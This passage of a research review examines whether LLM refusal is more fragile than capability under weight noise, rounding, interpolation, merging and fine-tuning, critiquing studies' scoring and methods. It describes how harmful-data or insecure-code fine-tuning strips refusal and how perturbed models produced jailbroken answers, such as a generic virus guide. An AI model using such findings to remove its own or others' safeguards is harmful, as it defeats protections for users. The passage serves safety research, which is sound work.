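This makes it more impressive that the model kept its arithmetic skill on the harmful-data line, even when the change was enormously exaggerated, but it also makes the safety result harder to interpret. If Chen et al. tested points 0.0005 apart, as they did for random noise, the first point was about 42 from the start, nearly 600 times the distance that the harmful fine-tuning covered. Refusal could have failed anywhere within that first step.

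The short distances also show that staying inside a random-noise basin doesn't protect a model. The harmful run barely moved the weights, measured by distance alone. Chen et al. limit their claim of protection to benign fine-tuning, which they define as training on data similar to the original training data. Alpaca falls outside that definition, although it contains nothing harmful and many people would call it benign.

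### Tolerance along the alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, compared a harmful direction with the direction of alignment itself, which they define as the aligned model's weights minus those of its unaligned base model. They measured the largest |α| at which safety still met a threshold:

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
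| Qwen2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the safety basin is narrow and runs along the alignment direction, with safety dropping steeply on either side. Their method, AsFT, penalizes any movement perpendicular to that direction during fine-tuning.

The tolerances may be large because moving forward along the alignment direction acts as more safety training, since it repeats the change that turned the base model into one that refuses. Moving backward undoes that change and must eventually remove refusal, because the base model lies in that direction. Yang and colleagues use |α|, which combines the two directions. A tolerance of 0.66 would be much stronger evidence that safety is robust if it held when moving backward. Peng and colleagues found a flat stretch near Llama 2 chat, which suggests some tolerance in the backward direction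 too, though on a different scale.

Moving forward along these lines could also damage capability without lowering the safety score, and Yang and colleagues do not plot capability along them. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) found, mainly with Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, that going past the instruction-tuned model, away from its base, badly degraded performance. If the models in *AsFT* behave the same way, capability could fail before safety on the forward half of the line.

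Safe LoRA steers fine-tuning toward the alignment direction by projecting the weight changes onto a subspace derived from the difference between the aligned and base models. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that this made Llama models safer but consistently less accurate across four fine-tuning datasets. Qwen models behaved differently, and one fine-tuned on science questions became both less safe and less accurate.

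As further evidence for the corridor, Yang and colleagues report that harmful updates are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random updates. But almost any two directions in a space this large are close to perpendicular, and the 0.0085 itself needs explaining, because it is far above the 0.00001 expected for random directions across seven billion weights. The relevant comparison is with harmless fine-tuning. If harmless updates are just as close to perpendicular, the angle does not distinguish them from harmful ones.

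The other piece of evidence is that penalising movement perpendicular to the alignment direction reduces unsafe answers. Llama 2 was fine-tuned to classify news stories on data containing 0% to 20% harmful examples. On average, it then gave unsafe answers to 21.5% of malicious requests without the penalty and 4.1% with it. Accuracy was about the same, at 83.3% without the penalty and 83.8% with it. Penalising movement along the alignment direction instead didn't help. But if that direction is a single line, penalising perpendicular movement restrains almost all movement, while penalising movement along the line restrains almost none. A general penalty on distance from the starting weights might therefore do as well, and would be a useful control.

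### Safety and skill at the same mixtures

People who merge models for practical reasons often report both a safety score and a task score for the same mixture. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 chat models on harmless data for reasoning, medical advice, coding and software tool use. Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every combination of model and task. Moving the weights part of the way back toward the original model often brought the ASR close to its old level while keeping most of the new skill, and sometimes the mixture did better on the task than the fine-tuned model.

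As the weights move from the aligned checkpoint toward the fine-tuned one, the model gains much of the new skill before it loses much of its refusal. This helps people who merge models, but gains in a new skill don't measure how easily a model loses its old ones. Farn and colleagues measured one old skill, following precise instructions, by testing Llama 3 on the IFEval benchmark. Fine-tuning also weakened this skill, most of all when the training data was reasoning or medical, and merging nearly restored it. On those interpolation paths, refusal and an existing skill weakened together.

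*SafeMERGE* (2025) merges selected layers of a fine-tuned model with those of a safety-aligned one and scores the result on GSM8K and on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests. The best compromises between the two put 60% to 90% of the weight on the fine-tuned model, so a fairly small share of the aligned weights in the merged layers was enough to recover much of the safety. This doesn't fit well with the idea that refusal vanishes after the slightest change to the weights, although the choice of layers may account for part of the effect.

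Hu and colleagues interpolated between the weights of base and instruction-tuned models, mostly along an arc, though straight lines gave a similar pattern. In the larger Gemma 3 models, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was highest about halfway between the two, at more than four percentage points above the instruction-tuned model. Toxicity, measured with the hate-speech benchmark ToxiGen, increased toward the base model. Scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, stayed stable.

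Interpolating from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B toward the base version appears to lower safety while raising capability. This contrast may be between what the model learned in pretraining and what it learned afterwards. Both versions already have the knowledge, scoring 42.4% (base) and 39.8% (instruction-tuned) on MMLU-Pro, so moving between them need not cause a large loss. Only the instruction-tuned version was trained to refuse requests and follow instructions, and instruction-following does decline toward the base. The evidence on safety is also indirect, because ToxiGen doesn't test refusal.

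When a model is moved toward a safer one, capability loss limits how far it can go. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) mixes each of six models with a version of itself trained further to resist attacks. For each, it reports the largest share of the hardened version, up to 50%, that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, within 0.05 of the original. That share was 10% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 20% or 30% for the three base models, and the full 50% for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B.

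The table sets these results side by side, starting each line from the aligned or original model.

| Study | Moving toward | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Pretrained Llama 2 | Flat at first, then lost | Not measured |
| Chen et al. | Official further-trained Qwen2.5 | Similar to random noise | Similar to random noise |
| Chen et al. | Harmful-data version | Lost almost at once | Similar to random noise |
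| Chen et al. | Insecure-code version | Narrower than for secure code | MMLU as wide as for secure code |
| Farn and colleagues | Version tuned for a harmless task | Falls toward the tuned end | New skill rises; instruction-following falls |
| *SafeMERGE* | Fine-tuned version, selected layers | Much of it kept at 60–90% | Much of the GSM8K gain present at 60–90% |
| Hu and colleagues | Base model | Toxicity rises | MMLU-Pro peaks near halfway in large Gemma 3 models; instruction-following falls |
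| *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* | Safety-hardened version | Hardening is the aim | CommonsenseQA sets a limit of 10–30% in four models |

### Lines chosen for what they remove

The most dramatic results in the table, those for the harmful-data direction, are the weakest evidence that refusal is fragile in general. Chen et al. obtained this direction by training the model to answer harmful requests, so the loss of refusal along it mainly confirms that the training worked. The training data and the safety test also both came from AdvBench, which ties the result even more closely to the training.

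Testing a model along only one line through weight space can make one of two equally fragile abilities look more fragile. Suppose that refusal and arithmetic scores each fall by one point per unit of distance in their own steepest direction, and that the cosine between these two directions is 0.02. Moving the weights 50 units in refusal's steepest direction lowers refusal by 50 points and arithmetic by one, while moving them 50 units in arithmetic's steepest direction does the reverse. An experimenter who tested only the first direction would wrongly conclude that safety is more fragile than capability.

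The harmful-data results show that a small change to the weights can remove refusal and leave the model's skill nearly untouched, so the two are separable. This matters to anyone who releases a model's weights, whether or not an equally small change could remove arithmetic. But the results don't show whether refusal or skill would fail first under a change made for other reasons.

The harmless fine-tuning by Farn and colleagues is better evidence on that point because they chose the tasks for their usefulness. Refusal weakened in all 12 combinations of model and task. The insecure-code direction is an intermediate case. Its training examples teach coding, not compliance with harmful requests, but Chen et al. chose them because others had found that they make models misaligned.

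The tests along the harmless lines don't cover existing skills that the fine-tuning didn't train. Researchers could test a model tuned on medical conversations on GSM8K, HumanEval and a factual test at every mixture, alongside the harmful requests. If refusal fell well before the other scores on most such lines, that would be hard to explain by the choice of line. The drop in instruction-following suggests that refusal may be less unusual in its fragility than its critics expect.

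### A line that removes arithmetic

The direct counterpart to interpolating toward a model trained on harmful data would be interpolating toward one trained on wrong answers to arithmetic problems, measuring both refusal and arithmetic along the way. The closest experiment is the worst-case search by Chen et al., in which every score had collapsed by the first plotted step.

That search was not constrained to preserve the model's other abilities. A change that stops a model from writing coherent text also stops it from doing arithmetic, so the easiest way to ruin arithmetic may be to ruin the whole model. A proper counterpart would have to limit the other damage, for example by finding the shortest change that halves the GSM8K score while keeping refusal and fluency within a few points of their original values. A second search would find the shortest change that halves refusal while keeping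 the GSM8K score and fluency similarly close to their original values. Comparing the two lengths would test whether refusal is easier to remove than arithmetic, but both searches would need much finer steps than those in the worst-case plots.

Without the restriction, the two kinds of training could also differ in their side effects. Training a model on wrong sums might weaken refusal, as training on insecure code did, while training it to comply might leave its arithmetic intact. Refusal would then fail along the line toward either trained model, but arithmetic only along the line toward the model trained on wrong sums. In that sense refusal would be more fragile, and the choice of line couldn't explain the difference.

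## Whether the difference comes from how the two are scored

Even when the line through weight space is chosen fairly, the way researchers score refusal and skill could make one look more fragile than the other. When Peng and colleagues perturbed the weights of Llama 2 chat, refusal stayed level for small perturbations and then dropped sharply, while MMLU scores fell gradually. Chen and colleagues found that both refusal and skill stayed level for small perturbations in newer models, and they attribute the disagreement to scoring.

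### Likelihoods and generated answers

Researchers can score a multiple-choice test by having the model write a reply and looking for its choice in the text. They can also compare the likelihood of each option, which is the probability the model assigns to that text, and take the most likely option as its answer. The second method doesn't require the model to write anything.

Chen and colleagues argue that likelihood-based scores change smoothly as the weights move, while scores of generated answers stay flat within a basin and then drop at its edge. Their plot of the likelihood itself is smooth. They attribute the slope that Peng and colleagues saw to scoring MMLU by log-likelihood. They add that marking each answer right or wrong does not fully explain the basins.

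The argument holds for likelihood, but Peng and colleagues plot accuracy. They describe their MMLU scores only as "5-shot", meaning that five solved examples come before each question, and don't say how they determined the model's choice. The instructions published with their code cover only the AdvBench run. Ranking the options by likelihood is a common way to run MMLU, so Chen and colleagues may well be right about the method, but even then accuracy wouldn't have to change smoothly.

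Suppose the right answer is B, and the model gives B a probability of 0.50 and C a probability of 0.30. If noise changes these to 0.42 and 0.38, the right answer becomes less likely, but the model still chooses B, so the question counts as correct until another option becomes more likely than B. Under either method, then, the score for each question changes all at once. Whether the average over many questions falls suddenly or gradually depends on how much the decision margins vary, as in the invented example at the start.

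Generation can still make the drop more abrupt. If noise stops the model from producing text the scorer can read, all the written answers fail together and accuracy can fall to zero. Ranking the four options by probability hides this failure, because one option always has the highest probability.

Small errors also compound over long answers. If each token has a 99.9% chance of being right, a 100-token solution has a 90% chance of containing no mistake. At 99% per token the chance is 37%, and at 95% it is 0.6%, while a one-token answer still has a 95% chance of being right. Real models can recover from some mistakes, so the true decline is less steep. This compounding may partly explain why arithmetic and coding scores collapse so abruptly, but it is a poor explanation for the sudden drop in refusals, since refusing usually takes only a few words.

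Besides scoring, the two experiments differed in their models, their selections of MMLU questions and how they scaled the noise. Isolating the effect of scoring would require using both methods to score the same noisy copies of one model on the same questions.

If generation does create plateaus, it can create them in safety scores too, because refusal rates are measured from generated text. The probability of a refusal could decline steadily while the replies stay the same. Using a smooth score for capability and generated text for safety would then make the two look different even if they declined in similar ways.

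### A floor of 25% and a ceiling near 100%

MMLU accuracy has less room to fall than the refusal rate. Guessing on MMLU's four-choice questions gives about 25% accuracy, and the accuracy axis in Peng and colleagues' figure runs from 20% to 60%. A subject can therefore lose at most 35 points before the model is guessing, while refusal can lose almost 100. A subject that starts at 30% can lose only five. The abstract algebra test has 100 questions, so the standard error at that accuracy is 4.6 points. If Llama 2 starts near 30% in algebra, perturbing its weights could reduce it to guessing without producing a clear drop in the curve.

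The axes don't exaggerate the contrast. The ASR axis runs from 0 to 100 and the accuracy axis spans 40 points, so in panels of equal height one point of accuracy appears 2.5 times as tall as one point of ASR. A sharp drop in accuracy should have been visible in any subject that starts well above 25%.

The refusal rate, on the other hand, starts near its ceiling. Llama 2 chat refuses 519 of the 520 AdvBench requests, so its refusals can weaken considerably before the rate changes. A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. In it, the model knows the answers to 40% of the MMLU questions and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 55%. The margins for refusal and knowledge follow bell curves with the same spread, and the perturbation lowers every margin equally.

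| Shift, in units of the spread | Refusal rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 55% |
| 1 | 97% | 33% |
| 2 | 81% | 26% |
| 3 | 46% | 25% |

Refusal stays nearly level and then drops steeply, while accuracy falls from the start, even though the perturbation weakens both equally. Different starting scores could therefore explain much of the difference in shape around Llama 2. But they would also make accuracy reach its floor first. At a shift of two, the model is nearly guessing on MMLU but still refuses four fifths of the harmful requests. In the real Llama 2, refusal seems to disappear while MMLU accuracy is still declining, and different starting scores cannot explain that order.

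There is some evidence that a safety score has no plateau around the original weights when it starts away from its ceiling. Peng and colleagues found that slight noise sharply lowered the success of jailbreaks on Llama 2 chat. In Kaya's tests, Llama-3.2-3B started at 45% compliance, and half the usual rounding error was enough to lower it. Both changes were toward refusal, and jailbreaks fitted closely to one set of weights may fail just because those weights have changed. Even so, the flat centre of a safety basin evidently depends on the prompts as well as the weights.

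### Easy and hard questions

Chen and colleagues found wider basins for MMLU than for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that also have four options. Random guessing gets about 25% on both, so the difference probably comes from difficulty. But small models often score close to 25% on GPQA even before their weights are perturbed, which makes the edge of the basin hard to locate.

The width of a "capability basin" therefore depends on which questions the experimenter asks, and the same should be true of safety. AdvBench requests are blunt (one asks for a tutorial on creating and distributing viruses), so they resemble easy exam questions. Safety would tend to look sturdy if AdvBench were compared with GPQA, and fragile if subtle jailbreaks were compared with simple arithmetic.

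### What rescaling conceals

Rescaling each score between its lowest and highest values, as Chen and colleagues do, puts the curves on one plot but hides how many points each ability has lost. A tolerance of 0.05 on the rescaled axis equals five points for a refusal rate that falls from 100% to zero, 4.4 points for a HumanEval score that starts at 88%, and two points for an MMLU score that falls from 65% to 25%. A fixed tolerance is therefore strictest for MMLU, which makes its measured basin narrower. No other basin was wider than MMLU's, so the rescaling can't explain that result.

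Rescaling could have contributed to the narrow safety basin in Mistral. If a model refuses only 60% of harmful requests at the start and 20% at its worst, rescaling stretches that 40-point range over the full height of the plot. The same tolerance then allows the refusal rate to drop by only two percentage points, which could happen by chance in a modest sample. Mistral's raw refusal rates would show whether this happened.

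### Repeated prompts and broken text

Peng and colleagues scored responses by detecting refusal phrases because this was the fastest method, and they cited a user study in which it agreed closely with GPT-4's judgments. The two methods may not agree as closely on heavily perturbed models, which produce kinds of text that working models rarely do.

Phrase detection can make a model look safer than it is. It did so with the pretrained Llama 2, which repeated its system prompt instead of refusing. That prompt warns against "unethical" and "illegal" content, and both words also occur in the chat model's refusals. Phrase detection can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because it counts sentence fragments with no refusal phrase as successful attacks. A harmful-content classifier would probably mark the same fragments as safe. A model so damaged that it produces only fragments could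 therefore have an ASR near 100% with phrase detection and near zero with the classifier.

A reply can also comply without providing anything harmful. In their May 2025 preprint, Chen and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights along the direction of fine-tuning on AdvBench and found that the model answered only with phrases like "Sure, here is", without any factual content. A phrase detector would count every such reply as a successful attack. They report in the preprint that the model rapidly lost all its capabilities along this direction, but in the conference version they report that its other skills held up. If the preprint is right, the result is much weaker evidence that refusal can fail while other capabilities survive.

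Two checks by Peng and colleagues make it unlikely that their cliff comes from one list of phrases or one set of requests. The basin kept a similar shape when they scored the replies with Llama Guard 2 instead of phrase detection, and when they used both scorers on their second set of prompts. However, these checks cover only Llama 2 chat, and they don't remove the ceiling, because changing the scorer doesn't make the requests harder to refuse.

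Their evidence that the model stays fluent after it stops refusing is less complete. Their perplexity scores come from ordinary MT-Bench prompts, so they don't directly measure the fluency of the noisy model's replies to harmful requests. Their figure also plots perplexity on the same 0-to-100 axis as the ASR. A rise from 5 to 10 would cover only a twentieth of the axis, even though it would mean the model gave each token half the probability on average.

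The fluent virus guide at α = −0.25 shows that refusal can fail before the text breaks down. But the guide begins by recommending that the reader identify the needs of the person or organization they are trying to help, which is generic advice with no technical content. The model no longer refused this request, but it may also have lost some of the skill needed to answer it. An ASR based on phrases can't distinguish a useful harmful answer from an empty one.

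### What scoring leaves unexplained

Scoring could explain most of why refusal shows a plateau while MMLU accuracy shows a slope. The ceiling on the refusal score can by itself flatten the start of that curve, and difficult questions can remove the plateau from the accuracy curve. Chen and colleagues' finding that skills also have basins supports this explanation, though the newer models they tested may partly account for the finding. The claim that only safety has a basin is therefore weak.

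Scoring is a less convincing explanation for refusal failing while the model still works. At α = −0.25, the model gave a correct sum and also wrote a virus guide, and neither result depends on a phrase list or a floor. But this is a single pair of replies, and at α = +0.25 capability failed before refusal, so the pair doesn't show how often refusal fails first.

Scoring problems are less likely to distort comparisons that use the same tests on different perturbations. Chen et al. used AdvBench and MMLU along the secure-code and insecure-code directions, and only the safety basin became narrower. Any ceiling or floor in the scores would have been the same along both directions. Scoring may still affect how wide each basin appears, but it is unlikely to explain why only safety changed.

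### A fairer comparison

The principle in the title of *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* applies equally to noise and rounding. An experimenter should run the safety and capability tests on the same perturbed copies of a model and have the model write its answers in both. Arithmetic problems without answer options would remove the 25% floor. The experimenter could also record the likelihood of a refusal and of a correct answer, which would give both abilities a smooth score in addition to the score from written answers.

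Incoherent replies need their own category. If a noisy model responds to 100 harmful requests with 40 refusals, 20 harmful answers and 40 incoherent replies, phrase detection would give an ASR of 60%, while a classifier that treats incoherent replies as safe would give 20%. A third of the coherent replies are harmful. Reporting all three counts avoids choosing among these figures. The skill test should likewise separate wrong answers from incoherent ones.

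The starting scores should also match. One way is to keep only requests that the original model refuses and questions that it answers correctly, so both scores start at 100%. With multiple-choice questions, this would include some that the model got right by chance. If a model reliably answers 40% of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest, it scores 55%, and 27% of its correct answers are due to chance. Slight noise could change those answers. Keeping only questions that the model gets right with the options in three different orders would cut that share to about 2%, if the guesses are independent. The harmful requests need a similar filter, such as keeping only those that the model refuses in three different wordings.

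Even if the original model scores 100% on both tests, it could still be closer to failing one than the other. A second run could use jailbreak prompts and harder problems, chosen so that the original model passes about 70% of each. If refusal failed first in both runs, the difference would probably not be due to the 100% ceiling or the choice of easy requests.

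## Whether safety rests on few weights or a sharp minimum

Scoring doesn't easily explain how a model can stop refusing while it still works, so the cause may lie in the weights. Safety training may change the weights only slightly, or refusal may depend on a small share of them. Safety training may also end in a sharp minimum, where a small step in most directions makes the model's handling of harmful requests much worse. Each of these explains a difference between safety and capability only if it applies more strongly to refusal than to skills.

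### A short update inside a wide basin

Chen et al. found that the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B are 25.98 apart in weight space. Noise with σ = 0.003, the size they give for the model's safety basin, has a length of about 251. Post-training therefore changed the weights by about a tenth of the length of noise the model can tolerate. Length alone doesn't determine whether noise undoes post-training. Noise as long as the post-training update has a σ of about 0.0003, but the model's AdvBench score doesn't change until σ exceeds 0.001, when the noise is more than three times as long as the update.

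The update survives because noise barely moves the weights along it. Noise with standard deviation σ on every weight also has standard deviation σ along any single direction, including the line from the instruct model back to the base model. At σ = 0.003, noise typically moves the model 0.003 along this line, which is 26 long, so it reverses about 1/9,000 of the update.

The rest of the noise, at right angles to the update, can still interfere with the update's effect, but less than the noise's length suggests. Suppose training changes a matrix with 3,600 rows and columns so that one input pattern produces one new output pattern. If the change has length δ, it adds an output of length δ‖x‖ for a matching input x. Noise ten times as long as the change adds an error of only δ‖x‖/6, because it is spread over every possible input. About a sixtieth of that error falls along the new output pattern.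 Real updates are less simple, but any update concentrated on a few patterns is partly protected in the same way.

The base model lies well inside the basin's radius, so a small change to the weights isn't necessarily safe, as was also true of the version trained on harmful data. Chen et al. didn't test base models, because such models can't hold a conversation.

The length of the update also isn't specific to safety, because the update comes from all the training after pretraining, including instruction-following, coding and arithmetic. A short update could explain why abilities learned late are more fragile than knowledge from pretraining, but not why refusal would fail before coding. In Qwen2.5-7B, coding has the narrower basin of the two.

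### Whether rounding or fine-tuning reverses the update

Rounding to 4 bits preserves such a small update on average, but adds error to it. In the earlier example of levels 0.01 apart, a base weight of 0.0340 that training moves to 0.0343 rounds to 0.03 either way, but one that moves from 0.0348 to 0.0351 rounds to 0.03 before training and 0.04 after. If weights are spread evenly between levels, a change of 0.0003 moves about 3% of them across a rounding boundary. Each of those changes by 0.01 after rounding, so the average change is still 0.0003. This is consistent with the many 4-bit builds whose refusal rates barely change.

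The explanation works most clearly for interpolation. Moving the weights 26 units back to the base model must remove whatever refusal the later training added, although noise of the same length has no measurable effect. Any change that points back along a short update can easily undo it, so it matters whether ordinary fine-tuning points in that direction.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for this in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned each model on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions and answers. One run used the examples with the largest gradients, meaning those that would change the weights most. These were often short-answer tasks, to which a chat model would normally give a much longer answer. Other runs used examples with gradients near the median, or examples chosen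 at random. The table gives VISAGE, the average depth of the safety basin, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Before | Largest gradients | Random | Median gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.5 | 48.8 | 57.0 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.7 | 48.9 | 52.8 | 59.3 |

Training on the largest gradients also brought the models' output probabilities closer to those of the pretrained versions. Bach and colleagues interpret this as elasticity, a tendency of aligned models to revert toward what they learned from the much larger pretraining data.

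Bach and colleagues have weaker evidence that the weights themselves move back toward the pretrained model. Over all the weights, the cosine between a training gradient and the direction back to that model is close to zero, as expected in so large a space. They therefore compared only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in a given component. In one matrix of Qwen's last layer, the cosine averaged 0.119 for large-gradient examples and 0.104 for median ones, while in the middle layers it was close to zero. Two random lists of 1,000 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so the last-layer values are probably not due to chance. But the difference between the two groups is too small to explain much of the gap in VISAGE, and Bach and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. VISAGE also measures only safety, so the basins for arithmetic or knowledge may have become shallower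 too.

### Dependence on a small share of the weights

The second explanation goes back to *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei et al., 2024), which argued that safety depends on a small part of the network, largely separable from the part that supports general ability. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao et al., 2026), by a different team from the one behind *AsFT*, later reported that fewer than 0.5% of neurons account for over 80% of the worst-case damage to safety.

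To find these neurons, Yang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell safe replies from unsafe ones using the last layer's activations. They then ranked neurons by how closely the vector each one adds to the activations matches the probe's direction. Perturbing the top 0.5% in the most harmful way produced over 80% of the total worst-case rise in the alignment loss, which is low when the model favors safe replies over unsafe ones. Perturbing the same number of random neurons produced a far smaller rise.

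The figure therefore measures the loss under a deliberately harmful change, not the share of refusals that disappear under random noise. It also has no matching figure for capability. If 0.5% of neurons also accounted for 80% of the worst-case damage to arithmetic, the concentration wouldn't be specific to safety.

Concentration doesn't by itself make a behavior more exposed to noise spread over all the weights. Let gᵢ be the change in the refusal margin per unit change in weight i. For small noise, the change in the margin has a standard deviation of

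σ · √(Σ gᵢ²)

Noise changes a margin by an amount with standard deviation 10σ whether the margin depends on 100 weights with gᵢ = 1 or on a million weights with gᵢ = 0.01.

Sparse dependence increases exposure to noise if the two margins are equal and each weight contributes a similar amount, because errors average out over fewer weights. With k weights of typical size w and noise of size σ, the error relative to the margin is (σ/w)/√k. Reducing k to 0.5% of its former value multiplies the error by √200, or about 14. But 0.5% of seven billion weights is still 35 million, so noise at 15% of the weights' size produces an error of only about 0.003% of the margin. Real models fail at such noise levels because errors also build up through dozens of layers, which this calculation leaves out. Even so, a small percentage of a large model contains enough weights for most independent errors to cancel.

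If noise of a given total length is instead confined to the critical 0.5% of weights, the noise on each of them is 14 times as large, and a trained change can also make all the errors push the same way. If refusal depends on few weights, it should therefore fail quickly in directions that alter those weights and hold up well in others. Rounding should weaken refusal when the largest errors fall on those weights. Kadadekar found slightly larger rounding errors on safety-related neurons, but the difference was about the same in builds that kept their refusals and builds that lost them.

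It is also unclear where the critical weights are. Liu and colleagues scored each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by how much the safety loss rose when they added noise to that layer or rounded its weights. Layers 12, 24, 29 and 31 scored highest. They also applied two standard pruning scores, SNIP and WANDA, which estimate how important each weight is to the network. SNIP selected layers 13 to 16, and WANDA selected layers 28 to 31. Evidently, the weights whose removal does the most harm are not always the ones where a small error does the most harm, so a result about removing weights doesn't directly apply to noise.

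In a more practical test, Yang and colleagues reduced the loss's sensitivity to weight changes in different sets of neurons during safety training of Llama-3-8B. They then measured the average attack success rate on four benchmarks unlike the training data. It was 28.8% without this step, 28.6% when they applied it to random neurons, 26.8% for all neurons and 26.3% for the selected ones. Selecting neurons therefore lowered the rate by only half a point compared with treating them all. On data like the training set, applying the step to the selected neurons gave a rate of 27.3%, slightly worse than the 26.6% without it.

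### Average and worst-case sharpness

The sharpness of a minimum can mean the expected rise in loss under noise. This is Liu and colleagues' robustness gap, which for small noise is ½ρ² times the sum of the curvatures. Sharpness can also mean the largest rise in loss that a change to the weights of a given length can cause, which depends on the steepest slope and the largest curvature.

A model's loss can curve sharply in its worst direction and still barely change under random noise. Yang and colleagues report a largest curvature of 25.2 for the safety loss of Llama-3-8B before safety training. Under noise of σ = 0.003, that direction adds only ½ × 0.003² × 25.2, or about 0.0001, to the expected loss.

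The same measurements count against the idea that safety training creates the sharpness. The largest curvature fell from 25.2 to 15.0 after direct preference optimization, and to 6.2 with ShaPO, Yang and colleagues' own method. At each step where it applies, ShaPO finds the small change to the selected neurons that raises the loss most, then trains the model to keep the loss low despite that change. In their formula for the distance at which a model becomes unsafe, cutting the curvature to a quarter doubles that distance.

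Part of the drop may come from success on the training examples. The preference loss for one pair of replies is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin in favor of the safe reply. Its curvature with respect to m falls from 0.25 at m = 0 to 0.045 at m = 3, so training that widens the margins tends to make this loss look flatter.

If safety sat in a sharp minimum, a rounding error and its mirror image would do about equal harm, because curvature is the same in both directions. Kaya found that they had mostly opposite effects in the two models with clear shifts, which suggests a slope. A sharp minimum would also make refusal drop soon after the weights left the aligned checkpoint along most interpolation lines, but Peng and colleagues found a flat stretch between Llama 2 chat and its base model.

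### Zeroth-order refinement

Liu and colleagues tried to reduce sharpness directly. They first gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then ten steps of zeroth-order refinement, which doesn't calculate a gradient. Each step instead draws a random direction v, measures the safety loss slightly ahead and slightly behind along it, and estimates

(f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)) / (2β) · v

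where β is a small distance. The model then moves against this estimate, averaged over eight draws. On average the estimate equals the gradient of the loss smoothed over nearby weights, so it can favor a flatter area even where the ordinary gradient is zero. Liu and colleagues prove that one small enough step from such a point reduces the expected robustness gap. Trained models only come near this condition, since, as Chen et al. point out, they usually stop where the gradient is small but not zero.

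The refinement took 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 for the safety training. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench requests according to three scorers: HarmBench's own classifier, Llama Guard 3 and a search for refusal phrases. Accuracy is the average over 11 general tasks. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ASR, no noise | ASR, noise σ = 2 | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, noise σ = 2 |
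|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7 / 8.3 / 13.3 | 16.7 / 22.3 / 28.3 | 67.8 | 59.9 |
| After safety training | 6.7 / 5.7 / 7.3 | 12.0 / 10.7 / 14.7 | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Refinement of all layers | 6.7 / 5.7 / 7.3 | 12.0 / 10.7 / 14.7 | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Refinement of four selected layers | 7.0 / 5.7 / 7.7 | 10.7 / 9.7 / 15.6 | 66.6 | 61.4 |

The σ here can't be a standard deviation in ordinary units, because adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 to every weight would destroy the model. Liu and colleagues may be reporting σ in thousandths.

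Refining all layers changed nothing under this noise. Refining only the layers with the highest sensitivity scores lowered two of the three rates by about one point and raised the third, for which another table in the paper gives 17.3% instead of 15.6%. The rates are multiples of 1/300 or 1/900, which suggests 300 requests. A rate near 10% would then have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so these changes are too small to count as an improvement. The ordinary safety training did much more to limit the effect of noise, which raised ASR by 14 points in the original model and by only five after that training, according to Llama Guard's labels.

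Refinement seems to work better when the model is then rounded to four bits. By the HarmBench classifier, the 4-bit model's ASR was 9.0% without refinement, 6.7% after refining all layers, 9.0% after refining the four selected layers, 11.3% after refining the layers chosen by SNIP, and 13.7% after refining those chosen by WANDA. Before rounding, all these models scored almost the same, and under weight noise the three versions with only selected layers refined were nearly identical.

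A change too small to matter on its own can still push some weights across a rounding boundary, which changes the rounding error. The 4-bit results may therefore mostly reflect the rounding error each version happened to get. Repeating the comparison with tiny random changes in place of the refinement would show how much the ASR varies for this reason alone.

The refinement barely affected utility. It changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points and raised perplexity from 9.41 to at most 9.42. The safety training before it had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by 1.2 points and raising perplexity from 8.28 to 9.41.

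### Sharpness of skill in the same model

Training can also flatten the minimum for general capability. Chen et al. pretrained a small GPT-2 model with random noise added to its weights at every step. When they later added noise of σ = 0.035, its loss on ordinary text rose from 3.11 to 3.52, while that of a normally trained model rose from 3.05 to 7.41. They also found that the basin widens as pretraining continues. Knowledge from a long pretraining could therefore end up in a flatter region than refusals from a short safety stage, which would make safety more fragile than capability. But Chen et al. also cite Springer et al., who link very long pretraining to less resistance to noise, and the GPT-2 model was not trained to refuse, so it can't show whether refusals are more fragile.

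Of the four teams, only Chen et al. compared the widths of safety and skill basins in the same chat models, and the safety basin was narrower than the general-knowledge basin in only one of the three models. Yang and colleagues give curvatures for the safety loss alone. Liu and colleagues don't report the sharpness of capability, but we can roughly calculate it for ordinary text from their perplexities, because the logarithm of perplexity is the model's loss per token. In the original Llama, noise of 1, 1.5 and 2 raised that loss by 0.23, 0.52 and 0.92, which is almost exactly proportional to the square of the noise, as the curvature formula predicts. Liu and colleagues report safety under noise as an ASR, not as a loss, so we can't do the same calculation for safety.

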